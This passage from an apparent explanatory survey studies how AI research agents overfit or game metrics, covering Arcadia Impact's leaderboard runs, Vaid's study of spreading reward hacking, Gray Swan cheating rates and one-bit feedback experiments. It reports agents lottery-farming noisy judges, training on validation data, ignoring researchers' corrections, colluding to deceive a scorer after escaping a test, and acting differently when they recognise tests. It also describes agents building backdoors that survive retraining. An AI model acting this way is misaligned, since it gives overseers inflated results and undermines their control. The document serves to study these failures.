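The design of those tests probably explains why. The maths test used problems from another contest and the coding test used harder problems, but neither change removes the pattern the agents exploited. The most common answer to a contest problem may still usually be correct, and a model that writes better programs than its rivals on easy problems may also do so on hard ones. An out-of-distribution test detects only the shortcuts that stop working on the new data, and the researchers did not know in advance which shortcuts the agents would find.

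The researchers recommend letting agents work on several datasets and fields during the search, then testing the resulting methods on entirely new ones. This makes it less likely that one accidental pattern will run through all the data. The approach would not catch an agent that runs the code, because running the code works on any dataset whose programs come with enough information to test them.

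### How much of the 0.97 is real

In the earlier example, with a teacher at 60%, a ceiling of 80% and 2,000 test examples, the standard error of a student's accuracy near the ceiling is about 0.9 points, or 0.045 of PGR. By a rough calculation, luck would make the best of a thousand equally good, independent methods score about 0.14 too high. A method with a true PGR of 0.83 could therefore reach 0.97, but one with a true PGR of 0.23 could not come close. The actual bias depends on the number of test examples, the gap between teacher and ceiling, and how similar the methods were.

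This covers only selection from noise. An agent that built each method on earlier scores could have fitted the test set more closely, and one that systematically recovered labels could have reached almost any score. The agents' code gives some evidence against the first possibility. In the tennis loop, the score rose as agents added corrections for individual tournaments. In this experiment, the methods grew more complicated early on, but later their PGR kept rising while their complexity barely changed. That makes a large collection of special cases unlikely, though a luckier seed can also raise the score without adding code.

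The evidence therefore supports a large improvement over the human baseline on the chat task, but gives much weaker support to the claim that the agents closed 97% of the gap. The drop to 0.47 on code does not show how much the 97% figure is inflated, because a method can work better on one task than on another.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites the experiment as an early example of agents optimising alignment metrics. It argues that at this stage people still have to judge whether agents are gaming a metric and whether the results hold outside the experiment. To help judge the 0.97 result, the researchers could rerun the winning method with new seeds and score it once on chat comparisons that no agent had used.

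## Arcadia Impact's runs with a shared and noisy leaderboard

Anthropic's nine agents shared their findings and got their scores from a remote server. Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, uses a similar arrangement for its automated research and adds a leaderboard that shows every agent how the others are doing. Its researchers have described three of these runs in detail.

In each run, four to six Claude agents receive a task and a description of the metric. They submit their findings as pull requests, the format programmers use to propose changes to shared code, with a hypothesis and a result in each. The system scores each submission on a held-out metric and posts the score. The other agents can read the submission and its comments. A run lasts about 16 hours and produces a couple of hundred submissions.

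Every submission gets a held-out score, which makes the held-out data a search split, even though the agents could develop their ideas on the public evaluation and treat the held-out score as a check. The leaderboard adds to the pressure, because each agent can learn from everyone's scores and has a reason to protect its rank.

### Check-ins

Arcadia's researchers found it hard to tell whether a run had gone well. They tried judging runs by the metric, by surveying the human researchers and by reading the transcripts closely, and now rely most on what they call a check-in. They copy an agent's conversation partway through the run and ask the copy about its work, while the original continues. A judge model then rates how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour match what the researcher wanted. A score of 0 means the agent is pursuing only the measurement, and 100 means it is pursuing the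 intended outcome.

Arcadia's researchers acknowledge that the agent may lie. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute counted an action as cheating if the rules explicitly prohibited it or if it went outside the permitted scope. It treats its counts as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases.

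The wording of a check-in can also influence the answer. One question asks whether the agent would behave differently if there were no competition. A reader of Arcadia's account objected that this is a strong cue, so a low score may partly reflect the question. The cue can't affect the run, because only the copy receives it.

The same reader thought the submissions were much better evidence, because they record what the agents did, but cheating is hard to find in them. Meta's HackBench tests whether models can identify the exact commands a research agent used to cheat. According to 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, the typical log is over a million characters long, and usually only one of its hundreds of commands is a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. A check-in can at least suggest which part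 of a log to read, even if nobody trusts the answer without checking it.

### A steadily rising score

In the first run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up concepts without making it less coherent. A bundle might link the colour red, dogs and triangles. The score was the model's accuracy on held-out data at filling in the rest of a bundle when given some of its items.

The score rose in steady steps, and the human researcher reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. But Arcadia's researchers found problems when they looked at what agents were doing where their check-in scores dropped. One agent had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had dismissed the public evaluation as uninformative and was optimising directly against the held-out score. A third had decided that the held-out score was mostly noise, and made more than ten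 submissions in a row with nearly identical settings, hoping that one would score well by chance.

Of these, only lottery-farming is clearly a way of gaming the score. Copying a rival mainly reduces variety, which matters because Anthropic's agents made less progress when they settled on similar ideas. The leaderboard rewards optimising against the held-out score, and an agent in Karpathy's loop does the same in every round.

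The rising curve could not have exposed the lottery-farming, because it plots the best score so far, which never falls and which a lucky resubmission raises just as a real discovery would. Arcadia's researchers judge that this was minor cheating that did not spoil the run. Scoring the winner once on fresh data would show how much of the improvement was luck.

They also suspect that the usual remedy, asking an AI to analyse the logs, would not have helped. A researcher who believes a run went well will probably ask the AI to look for what they already expect.

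### A metric that stopped working

In the second run, the agents had to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger. The backdoor had to survive further training on other material without harming the model's general abilities. The agents submitted trained models, and the scorer put each one through a fixed course of further training, then measured whether the backdoor was still there and how capable the model remained.

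The task was too easy for its metric, and scores reached the maximum almost at once. The agents then built harder tests and used them to improve their methods. They eventually found a way to install backdoors that random further training did not remove. Arcadia's researchers consider this by far the most successful of the three runs. They think it went well because the agents could no longer raise the score and so were free to pursue the purpose of the task.

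When Arcadia Impact repeated the run with one agent fewer, the agents again concluded that the metric had saturated, built stronger attacks and tried much the same strategies. The behaviour therefore looks reproducible, at least on this task. The repeat doesn't show that saturation caused the good work, because the other two runs differed in subject as well as in metric. A fairer test would use the same backdoor task for all agents, giving some the saturated metric and others one that is harder to saturate.

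Agents that write their own tests also take over part of the designer's job, and their tests can be misleading, as the expert's objective was in the search for logic solvers. The backdoor agents had less reason to exploit their own tests, since a high score on them did not earn a place on the leaderboard. A person still had to check the results, which became harder during the run as the agents used more private shorthand in their reports. The title of one late report described a result that "completes the keying x meta 2x2".

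To remedy this, another reader suggested that the research agent submit instructions instead of a finished solution. A second agent would carry them out and get the score. Instructions clear enough for the second agent to follow should also make sense to a person.

### An essay that hardly changed

The third task had no obvious measure of success. Arcadia asked the agents to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that researchers were picking up opinions on AI safety from conversations with Claude. A language model judged the post on several criteria.

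The researchers hoped the agents would keep adding evidence and improving the argument. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed except in its wording and the order of its sentences. The agents had quickly worked out how the judge scored and noticed that its scores were noisy. All of them ended up resubmitting the same work until it happened to get a new high score.

In the concepts run, a near-copy of a method might have trained a slightly better model, but when an unchanged essay gets a higher score the second time, the gain is entirely luck. Lottery-farming works whenever the scorer is noisy, resubmitting takes little effort and the leaderboard keeps the best result. If the leaderboard had shown the average of all the scores for each text, the agents would have gained nothing by resubmitting it. They could have got round that rule by changing a few words, unless the judge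 also scored each essay several times and used the average.

During the run, the researchers tried to correct the agents by asking them to do good science. These requests conflicted with the original prompt, which told the agents to maximise the score, and the agents mostly gave that prompt priority. This is worrying in a system that people are supposed to supervise, although an agent with two conflicting instructions has to disobey one of them.

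A second run used Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Fable 5, lasted 16 hours instead of 6, and had a different number of agents and no interventions. The agents again exploited the noise in the judge's scores. In both runs, agents found the same main piece of evidence without hints from the researchers. They noticed that one test in Inspect, a widely used program for evaluating AI models, always uses a Claude model, and they calculated what share of the changes to Inspect's code Claude had written.

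The human researcher judged the whole second attempt a failure, but the check-ins showed periods of real work. After one agent restarted with an empty conversation, it stopped resubmitting its rivals' work and began collecting posts from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to trying to raise its score. Other agents also paused defending their rank to test their claims with outside AI models.

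Arcadia's researchers add that the task itself may have encouraged the gaming. It required agents to argue for one conclusion whatever the evidence showed, so they may have inferred that misrepresenting results was acceptable.

### Telling an agent about a hidden test

A possible remedy is to tell the agent that the visible score isn't the real goal. One of the readers had tried this in a personal project, in which Claude Fable had to write a program that redraws pictures as polygons, as close to the originals as possible. Claude could use one set of images freely and submit programs for a score on a second, hidden set. The reader told Claude that the true goal was to do well on a third set, which it would never see, and warned it not to overfit the other two.

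Claude had to make 20 submissions. The last 13 used the same algorithm with different random seeds, chosen to lower the error on the second set. The reader points out that this was a poor strategy for the stated goal, since Claude had a limited number of submissions.

This is an anecdote about one run, with no comparison run that left out the warning. The requirement to submit 20 times may also have contributed, since an agent that had run out of ideas after seven submissions would still have had to submit something. The third set could still serve as a final test split.

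### How cheating spreads through a group

Arcadia's essay runs can't establish whether each agent discovered lottery-farming for itself or picked it up from the others, because all the agents faced the same noisy judge and could read the same submissions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, controlled what each agent could see of its teammates' work. The study had 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance.

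The agents received programming problems from *ImpossibleBench*, each with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. The instructions prohibited changing the tests or writing code to fit particular test cases, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete a task.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before any agent could see a teammate's work. Team agents cheated more because their instructions included a sentence stating that the system would accept a submission if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

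Once agents could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The 33% and 94% figures are both for GPT-5.6 Luna. The gap between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because some problems may make every agent more likely to cheat. Experiments with planted cheats avoid that difficulty. In one, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

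Rejecting a cheat reduced further cheating but did not stop it, since a rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Warnings in the team chat worked better before the system had accepted anything. With one unlabelled cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning.

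The effect also depended on the agent's own conversation. Agents were given a second problem in the same conversation, where they could see no teammate's work. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is consistent with Arcadia's agent going back to research after it restarted with an empty conversation.

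A leaderboard resembles Vaid's acceptance label, since it shows everyone which submissions the system has rewarded. The comparison is limited because Vaid's agents broke an explicit rule, while Arcadia's were trying to maximise a score as instructed. Arcadia's agents were also Claude models, and the only Claude model Vaid tested, Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

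Agents have also cooperated on cheating without an approved shared workspace. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

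### Cheating rates of the newest models

News reports in December 2026 said that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward hacking test gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheats. The table combines rates from the tracker with others that Faisal reports.

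| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The individual rates are uncertain (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

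These rates don't contradict Vaid's, because the tasks are so different. Vaid's agents could pass only by cheating, and many of them had just seen a teammate do so. Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly, to include reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crossing a boundary, as well as tampering with the scorer. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. A model that is careful with other people's files may still resubmit an essay 50 times.

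*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports higher rates for the same models. On a benchmark of tasks designed to tempt agents into cheating, the average was about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5. On one of these tasks, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had hardly any effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's low rates elsewhere may therefore partly reflect an ability to recognise tests, though peralice describes the work as tentative.

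Small changes to the instructions can matter just as much. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that the test would measure its ability to play chess, and left a strong chess program available to it. Astra used the program in all 20 games and never mentioned it. Hoang then defined "your own ability" in the instructions as what the model could work out by its own reasoning, and Astra did not use the program in any of five attempts. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably have counted the program as part of its ability under the first wording.

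Resubmitting an essay under instructions to maximise its score is ambiguous in the same way, so a low rate of outright cheating doesn't reliably predict how a model will treat a leaderboard. peralice also gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose scorer had known flaws. The model moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program the scorer measured, and tuned the rest to the evaluation examples.

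## An experiment that cut feedback to one bit

The agents in Anthropic's and Arcadia's experiments received a numerical score for every submission, and some of them exploited it. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (June 2026), Bertran, Roth and Wu tested a scorer that told an agent only whether its latest model had beaten its best one so far. These agents did as well as agents that saw full scores. In a separate test, agents that could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the score by any means overfitted badly.

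The agents were copies of Claude Opus in a loop much like Karpathy's, and their instructions were headed "autoresearch". Five of the eight tasks involved classification: incomes in census data, simulated gene-expression data, the sentiment of film reviews, and the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the other three, the agents trained a language model, an image generator and a reward model, which predicts the answers people prefer.

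Karpathy's agent had the validation text on its own machine, but in this experiment the validation examples stayed outside the agents' workspace, and the agents had to submit their models or predictions to an evaluation program. For the final test, the researchers used a separate holdout set that no agent could reach.

### Why a short message limits overfitting

Suppose the engineer in the email example can study the 5,000 labelled emails for as long as she likes. She then sends a ten-bit message to a colleague who has never seen them, and he builds the program from that message. Ten bits allow 1,024 messages, so he can build at most 1,024 programs. However closely she has studied the emails, she can only pick the program that happens to score best on them. If the programs were equally good and independent, picking the best one would inflate the score by about 1.8 points.

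Dwork and colleagues used this idea in 2015 alongside differential privacy, the technique behind Thresholdout. The two give different kinds of protection. A short message may expose one person's record. Differential privacy prevents that but doesn't limit the length of an answer.

The bound on the error takes four steps to derive:

1. Take a program that someone fixed before drawing the n validation examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its score is more than ε away from its true accuracy is at most 2e^(−2nε²).
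2. List the programs that the colleague would build from each of the M possible messages. This list does not depend on the validation examples, so step 1 applies to every program on it.
3. The chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. This is the union bound. The chance that any program on the list is off by more than ε is therefore at most 2M × e^(−2nε²).
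4. Set this equal to δ, the acceptable risk of being wrong, and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n)).

The engineer's message is one of the M possible messages, so the bound holds however she chose it. For a ten-bit message, 5,000 emails and 95% confidence, the bound is 3.3 percentage points. Each extra bit doubles M but adds only ln 2 to the numerator, so for long messages the bound grows roughly with the square root of the message's length.

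In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) applied the argument to human researchers. A neural network has millions of parameters, but they counted only the bits an expert would need to train an equivalent one. For ResNet-152, a well-known image classifier, that took 426 bits beyond what the paper on an earlier network, AlexNet, had described. The correct label was missing from ResNet-152's five best guesses for 4.49% of the ImageNet validation images. By their bound, the true rate was at most 7.39%, with 95% confidence.

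### The one-bit Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder publishes a rounded score when a team clearly beats its previous best. Bertran and colleagues used a version that returns only "improved" or "not improved" and counts any improvement, however small. A run ends after 50 submissions or 7 improvements, whichever comes first.

The agent's knowledge of the validation set consists entirely of these answers. To apply the bound, the researchers therefore count the possible sequences of answers. The first submission always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat, so at that point M = 1. By the seventh improvement, the other six could have fallen anywhere among the remaining 49 submissions, which gives M = 13,983,816. The researchers divide the 5% risk of error equally among the seven improvements, so δ = 0.05/7 for each. With 5,000 examples, the margins are

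first improvement: √(ln(2 × 1 × 7 / 0.05) / 10,000) ≈ 2.4 points

seventh improvement: √(ln(2 × 13,983,816 × 7 / 0.05) / 10,000) ≈ 4.7 points.

Allowing for fourteen million possible histories only doubles the margin. With 1,000 submissions instead of 50, and the same limit of seven improvements, the margin would widen to about 6.4 points. If the scorer returned exact accuracies, each could take 5,001 values, and the margin for the fiftieth model would be about 20 points. The researchers must fix both limits before the run, because choosing them afterwards to suit the results would invalidate the count.

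In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to an AI agent that improves another agent's prompts and tools. Their formula gives an upper limit on how much the selected version's validation score can, on average, exceed its true performance. The table shows this limit for six rounds of feedback.

| Feedback after each round | Limit with 50 examples | Limit with 5,000 examples |
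|---|---|---|
| None | 14 points | 1.4 points |
| One bit | 25 points | 2.5 points |
| Exact score | 51 points | 7.3 points |
| Which examples improved or got worse | No useful limit | No useful limit |

Listing the changed examples gives no useful guarantee, however large the set is, because the information in the list grows as fast as the set. The agent in *VERSE* gets a shortened list like this for its 50 validation tasks, along with its scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound guarantees little when the feedback can take so many values, and they measure final performance on separate tasks.

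### One bit compared with full scores

On all eight tasks, agents with one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout set as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. The researchers ran each kind of agent three times per task and kept everything else the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the feedback, though three runs are too few to detect a small difference.

Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between very different methods, whose effects were large enough to show up in a single bit of feedback. The agents also had at least 20,000 labelled training examples for each classification task, so they could have set some aside and measured smaller differences themselves.

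The one-bit runs also came with a guarantee on the five classification tasks. The table gives the final accuracy and the larger side of its 95% margin.

| Task | Validation examples | Improvements | Accuracy | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated gene expression | 20,000 | 7 | 74.9% | 2.1 |
| Census income | 50,000 | 7 | 81.9% | 1.2 |
| Film-review sentiment | 20,000 | 4 | 94.3% | 1.0 |
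| ImageNet | 25,000 | 7 | 66.0% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 7 | 93.9% | 2.5 |

The margin for CIFAR-10 is 2.5 points instead of 4.7 because the researchers replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a tighter one for right-or-wrong answers. The tighter inequality is possible because an accuracy near 94% varies less from sample to sample than one near 50%. The actual gaps between validation and holdout accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points, within the margins. The guarantee doesn't cover the other three tasks, because their losses have no fixed upper limit.

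The experiment shows that a designer can gain a guarantee by withholding the exact scores, with little or no loss of performance on tasks like these. It doesn't show that one-bit feedback prevented overfitting, because the agents with full scores didn't overfit either. Their validation and holdout results stayed close together in runs of up to several hundred iterations.

An optimiser can still game one-bit feedback. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) proves this for programs that can recognise which kind of test example they are running on. Suppose there are 12 equally common kinds, arranged in six pairs. For each pair, the optimiser submits a program that does very well on one kind and equally badly on the other, and asks whether it beats an ordinary program. The answer reveals which kind happens to be more common in the test set. The optimiser then builds a program that does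 well on the more common kind in every pair.

The final program is no better than the ordinary one on fresh data, but in Gallego's simulation with 48 test examples, six answers were enough to raise its score on those examples by about 14 points out of 100. By the same scaling, 50 answers on 5,000 examples would gain about 4 points. The bound for 50 unrestricted yes-or-no answers is about 6 points, so it is not much more pessimistic than necessary. Gallego's attack compares each program with a fixed one, so it would need some changes to work against the Ladder, which compares each model with the best so far.

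The Ladder also gives less protection when people judge a model by several criteria. A model with a mediocre average may be the best at mathematics, so many more submissions count as improvements. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four benchmarks for language models, each with five to ten criteria. They submitted thousands of programs that sent each question to one of two language models at random, then combined the programs by majority vote.

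Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of leaderboard. One published a result only when it set a new record for the overall score. The other published a submission's scores on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. The attacker ranked first on the leaderboard but not on fresh data in 49% of trials with the first kind and 95% with the second. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes such overfitting.

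### Rebuilding a model from 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues also tested whether an agent's discoveries would fit into a short message. They proceeded as follows:

1. One agent, the explorer, searched with full scores.
2. For each new best model, a second agent read the explorer's logs and code and described the method in at most 64 tokens, and again in at most 32. Other agents checked the description for gaps and ambiguities.
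3. A fresh agent, the reproducer, received only the description and the training data. It wrote its own code and trained a model, with instructions not to try out different settings.
4. The researchers scored the reproducer's model on the validation and holdout sets.

One description for CIFAR-10 listed a type of network, its layer sizes and a few training settings. The description for the language model was in dense shorthand, in which "12L 768" meant 12 layers with a width of 768.

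For both lengths, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The three failures were two of the seven ImageNet checkpoints and one of the eight for CIFAR-10. The researchers also took one language model with about 30 non-standard settings and shortened its description until the description stopped working. Performance held up at 16 tokens but dropped sharply at 8, when the description no longer included the batch size and two details of the network.

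The 5% criterion is lenient on some tasks. On film reviews, a reproducer could pass with 89.6% accuracy if the explorer reached 94.3%, but reproducers given a blank description averaged 91.1%. On the census task they averaged 79.2%, which is also within 5% of the 81.9% in the table above. The eight passes on these two tasks are therefore weak evidence that the descriptions carried useful information. The simulated gene data are better evidence because a blank description gave only 61.8% there, compared with 74.9% for the best model in the one-bit runs.

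The formal guarantee is also weak at this length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token message is about 20 points on 5,000 examples. It counts every possible string of tokens, though only a tiny fraction are sensible descriptions of training methods. It also applies only to the reproducer's model, so a close match suggests the explorer's method was simple but doesn't guarantee the explorer's own score.

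### When agents could read the validation examples

The researchers then tried to make the agents overfit. They let the explorer read the validation examples and their labels, and told it that its "SOLE OBJECTIVE" was to maximise the validation score. They also told it that past agents had achieved very strong results on the same task.

At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. On every task, agents found that the best way to raise the score was to train on the validation data. Some mixed it into the training set, and others switched to it for a final phase of training.

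Fresh reproducers then received descriptions of up to 128 tokens. Their results followed the explorer's holdout results rather than its inflated validation scores. The researchers flagged a checkpoint when the explorer's validation result was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. This rule flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64.

However, the reproducers could hardly have matched the inflated scores, because they had no validation data and were instructed to ignore any part of the description that mentioned using it. The test is therefore good at detecting agents that train on evaluation data. It remains unproven for adaptive reuse, because that caused no noticeable overfitting in the experiment. A 5% threshold would also miss most of the small gains that decide rankings on benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified.

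False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where overfitting is rarer. If 2% of checkpoints were overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, a thousand checkpoints would produce 20 correct flags and about 92 false ones. A failed reproduction is a good reason to inspect the code, but it doesn't prove that the explorer cheated.

### Why the contrast does not isolate visibility

Seeing the validation examples may not have caused the overfitting, because the researchers changed the prompt along with the access on all eight tasks. On five, they also used smaller validation sets, cutting CIFAR-10's from 5,000 images to 200 and ImageNet's from 25,000 to 500. For CIFAR-10, they also gave 10% of the training and validation images wrong labels, which rewards memorisation.

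An agent can't train directly on examples it can't read, so access was necessary for this exploit. The experiment doesn't show whether access was sufficient, because agents with the same access and a neutral prompt might have left the validation data alone. In Vaid's study, one extra sentence in the instructions greatly increased cheating, so the prompt could account for much of the difference.

Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the agents' access to the tests. A similar design here would combine each prompt with each level of access on the same data. In particular, runs with the aggressive prompt but only numerical scores would show whether pressure alone leads agents to extract labels from their scores, as some of Anthropic's agents did.

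### Memorised datasets

The experiment's limits on feedback and on descriptions both depend on the agent having no other source of information about the validation set. That may not be true for public datasets. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Bordt and colleagues that GPT-4 could reproduce the well-known Iris and Wine datasets in full. An agent that remembered the labels would need no feedback. The reproducer is a copy of the same model and would remember them too, so even a very short description could pass the test.

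Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this risk but give reasons to doubt that it affected their results. The explorers improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and the reproducers did worse when the descriptions became too short. Both findings are evidence that the agents didn't simply recall the answers. The researchers also cite the small gaps between validation and holdout results, but this evidence is weaker. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the two sets are halves of the same public test set, so memorisation could have raised both scores equally.

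An agent may also have learned from other people's use of the test set. Arora and Zhang require an expert who knows nothing discovered after the test set was created. They would not let a description say "Use Batch Normalization", because that technique may have become popular by doing well on these same test sets. A CIFAR-10 description in the new experiment includes batch normalization, and the reproducer already knew what it meant. The 32-token limit therefore does not account for what the model had already learned from years of research on CIFAR-10.

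This bias is probably small, since the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets showed little sign of overfitting to the originals. The researchers generated the simulated gene data themselves, which largely avoids both problems. For the other tasks, they suggest using data collected after the model's training ended.

### Good scores on the wrong metric

The guarantee covers only sampling error, not shortcuts such as the web-form footer in the email example. The instruction "look for the web-form footer" would fit easily into 32 tokens, and a fresh agent could follow it, so the shortcut would pass the reproduction test.

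Gallego found shortcuts of this kind in programs for graphics chips. Three leading AI models tried to make the programs faster, and a loop kept each version that improved the measured speed. Nobody told the models to game the measurement. Of 53 improvements, 16 did not carry over to a configuration the loop had never measured. Two of the 16 were harmless because the hardware was already running close to its limit on the new configuration.

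In one task, every measured configuration had a parameter d equal to 2. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a special routine for that value, which it called "the benchmark case". The program ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations, but 10% slower on the unmeasured one, where d was 3. Opus had received detailed results for each configuration, but a speed-up that large would also have counted as an improvement under one-bit feedback.

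## AIDE², an agent rewritten by another that reads its held-out grade

The designer of a search can be an AI agent. In AIDE², a system built by Weco AI, one agent does research and a second agent rewrites the first one's code to make it a better researcher. The first agent never sees its results on private data, but the second reads them after every rewrite. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run in which the system accepted seven rewrites.

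### Two loops and two objectives

The inner agent runs an ordinary autoresearch loop on a program until it has spent a fixed sum of money, then hands in one version of its own choosing. The outer agent treats the inner agent's code as the program to improve. Each round has four steps:

1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, and rewrites the best one.
2. The new version works on a fixed set of tasks, guided by its score on each task's public data.
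3. The system scores the solutions it hands in on private data and averages these scores into a grade.
4. If the grade beats the best so far, the new version replaces the old one.

The tasks involve training machine-learning models, writing algorithms for combinatorial puzzles, and improving the code and prompts around other AI agents. If P(x) is the public score of a solution x and H(x) is its score on private data, the objectives are

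inner agent: find a solution x with a high P(x)

outer agent: find an agent a with a high g(a), the average of H(x) over the solutions that a hands in.

A trick that raises P without raising H doesn't raise the grade, so the outer loop favours agents whose solutions also work on private data. But the outer agent can still overfit that data. For example, the private examples for one puzzle might suit a cautious strategy by chance. The outer agent adds a line telling the inner agent to be cautious and sees the grade rise, so the system keeps the line. The inner agent's solutions are now slightly overfitted to private examples it has never read.

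The outer agent's reviewer, the component that interprets results, also explores the files that each evaluation leaves behind. These files could reveal much more about the private data than the grade, which is a single average.

### Data that nobody has read

Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the private grades can't show whether the gains extend beyond the data used to choose the agents, so they tested the agents on four benchmarks that the run hadn't used. If they revised AIDE² in light of those results, the benchmarks would have the same limitation, because they would have influenced the design of AIDE² itself.

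| Who is choosing | What guides the choice | What can test the result |
|---|---|---|
| The inner agent, among solutions | Public scores | Private data |
| The outer agent, among versions of the inner agent | Grades from private data | Outside benchmarks |
| Weco's researchers, among versions of AIDE² | Results on the outside benchmarks | Benchmarks they have not yet used |

Each level of design needs test data that has not been read at that level. This doesn't require an endless supply of test sets, because data that nobody has read can test every level at once, but only until someone acts on the result.

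### The eight-day run

The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. The system accepted seven of them (the 2nd, 6th, 28th, 39th, 47th, 63rd and 85th), which raised the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. That agent also served as the outer agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, while the inner agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

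Some of the rise must be luck, because the best of a hundred equally good versions would score about 2.5 standard deviations too high. For noise alone to produce the whole rise of 0.075, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.03. The paper gives no standard deviation, but it describes differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs. If the standard deviation were 0.01, luck could account for about a third of the rise.

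Srikanth and colleagues point out that when a lucky grade gets a rewrite accepted by mistake, later rounds edit that code. The grade also sets too high a standard for the next rewrite, so the system may reject real improvements.

Across the three runs combined, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current best on the public score, so a system that selected on public scores would have made different choices. Noise could account for all of these cases, which means they don't show that the rewrites had gamed the public data. If a rewrite is exactly as good as the current best and the errors in its public and private scores are independent, it has an even chance of a higher public score whatever its private grade.

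### Results on four outside benchmarks

Three of the benchmarks resemble the tasks in the run but don't include any of them. ALE-Bench consists of programming-contest puzzles, MLE-Bench of Kaggle competitions, and FML-Bench of problems in real research code. WeatherBench 2 differs more from those tasks, since the agents had to improve a physics-based weather model. The table shows each agent's mean score and standard error. AIDE₀ is the agent at the start of the run, and the other subscripts refer to the rewrites.

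| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench (percentile) | FML-Bench (% improvement) | WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 67.8 ± 0.6 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
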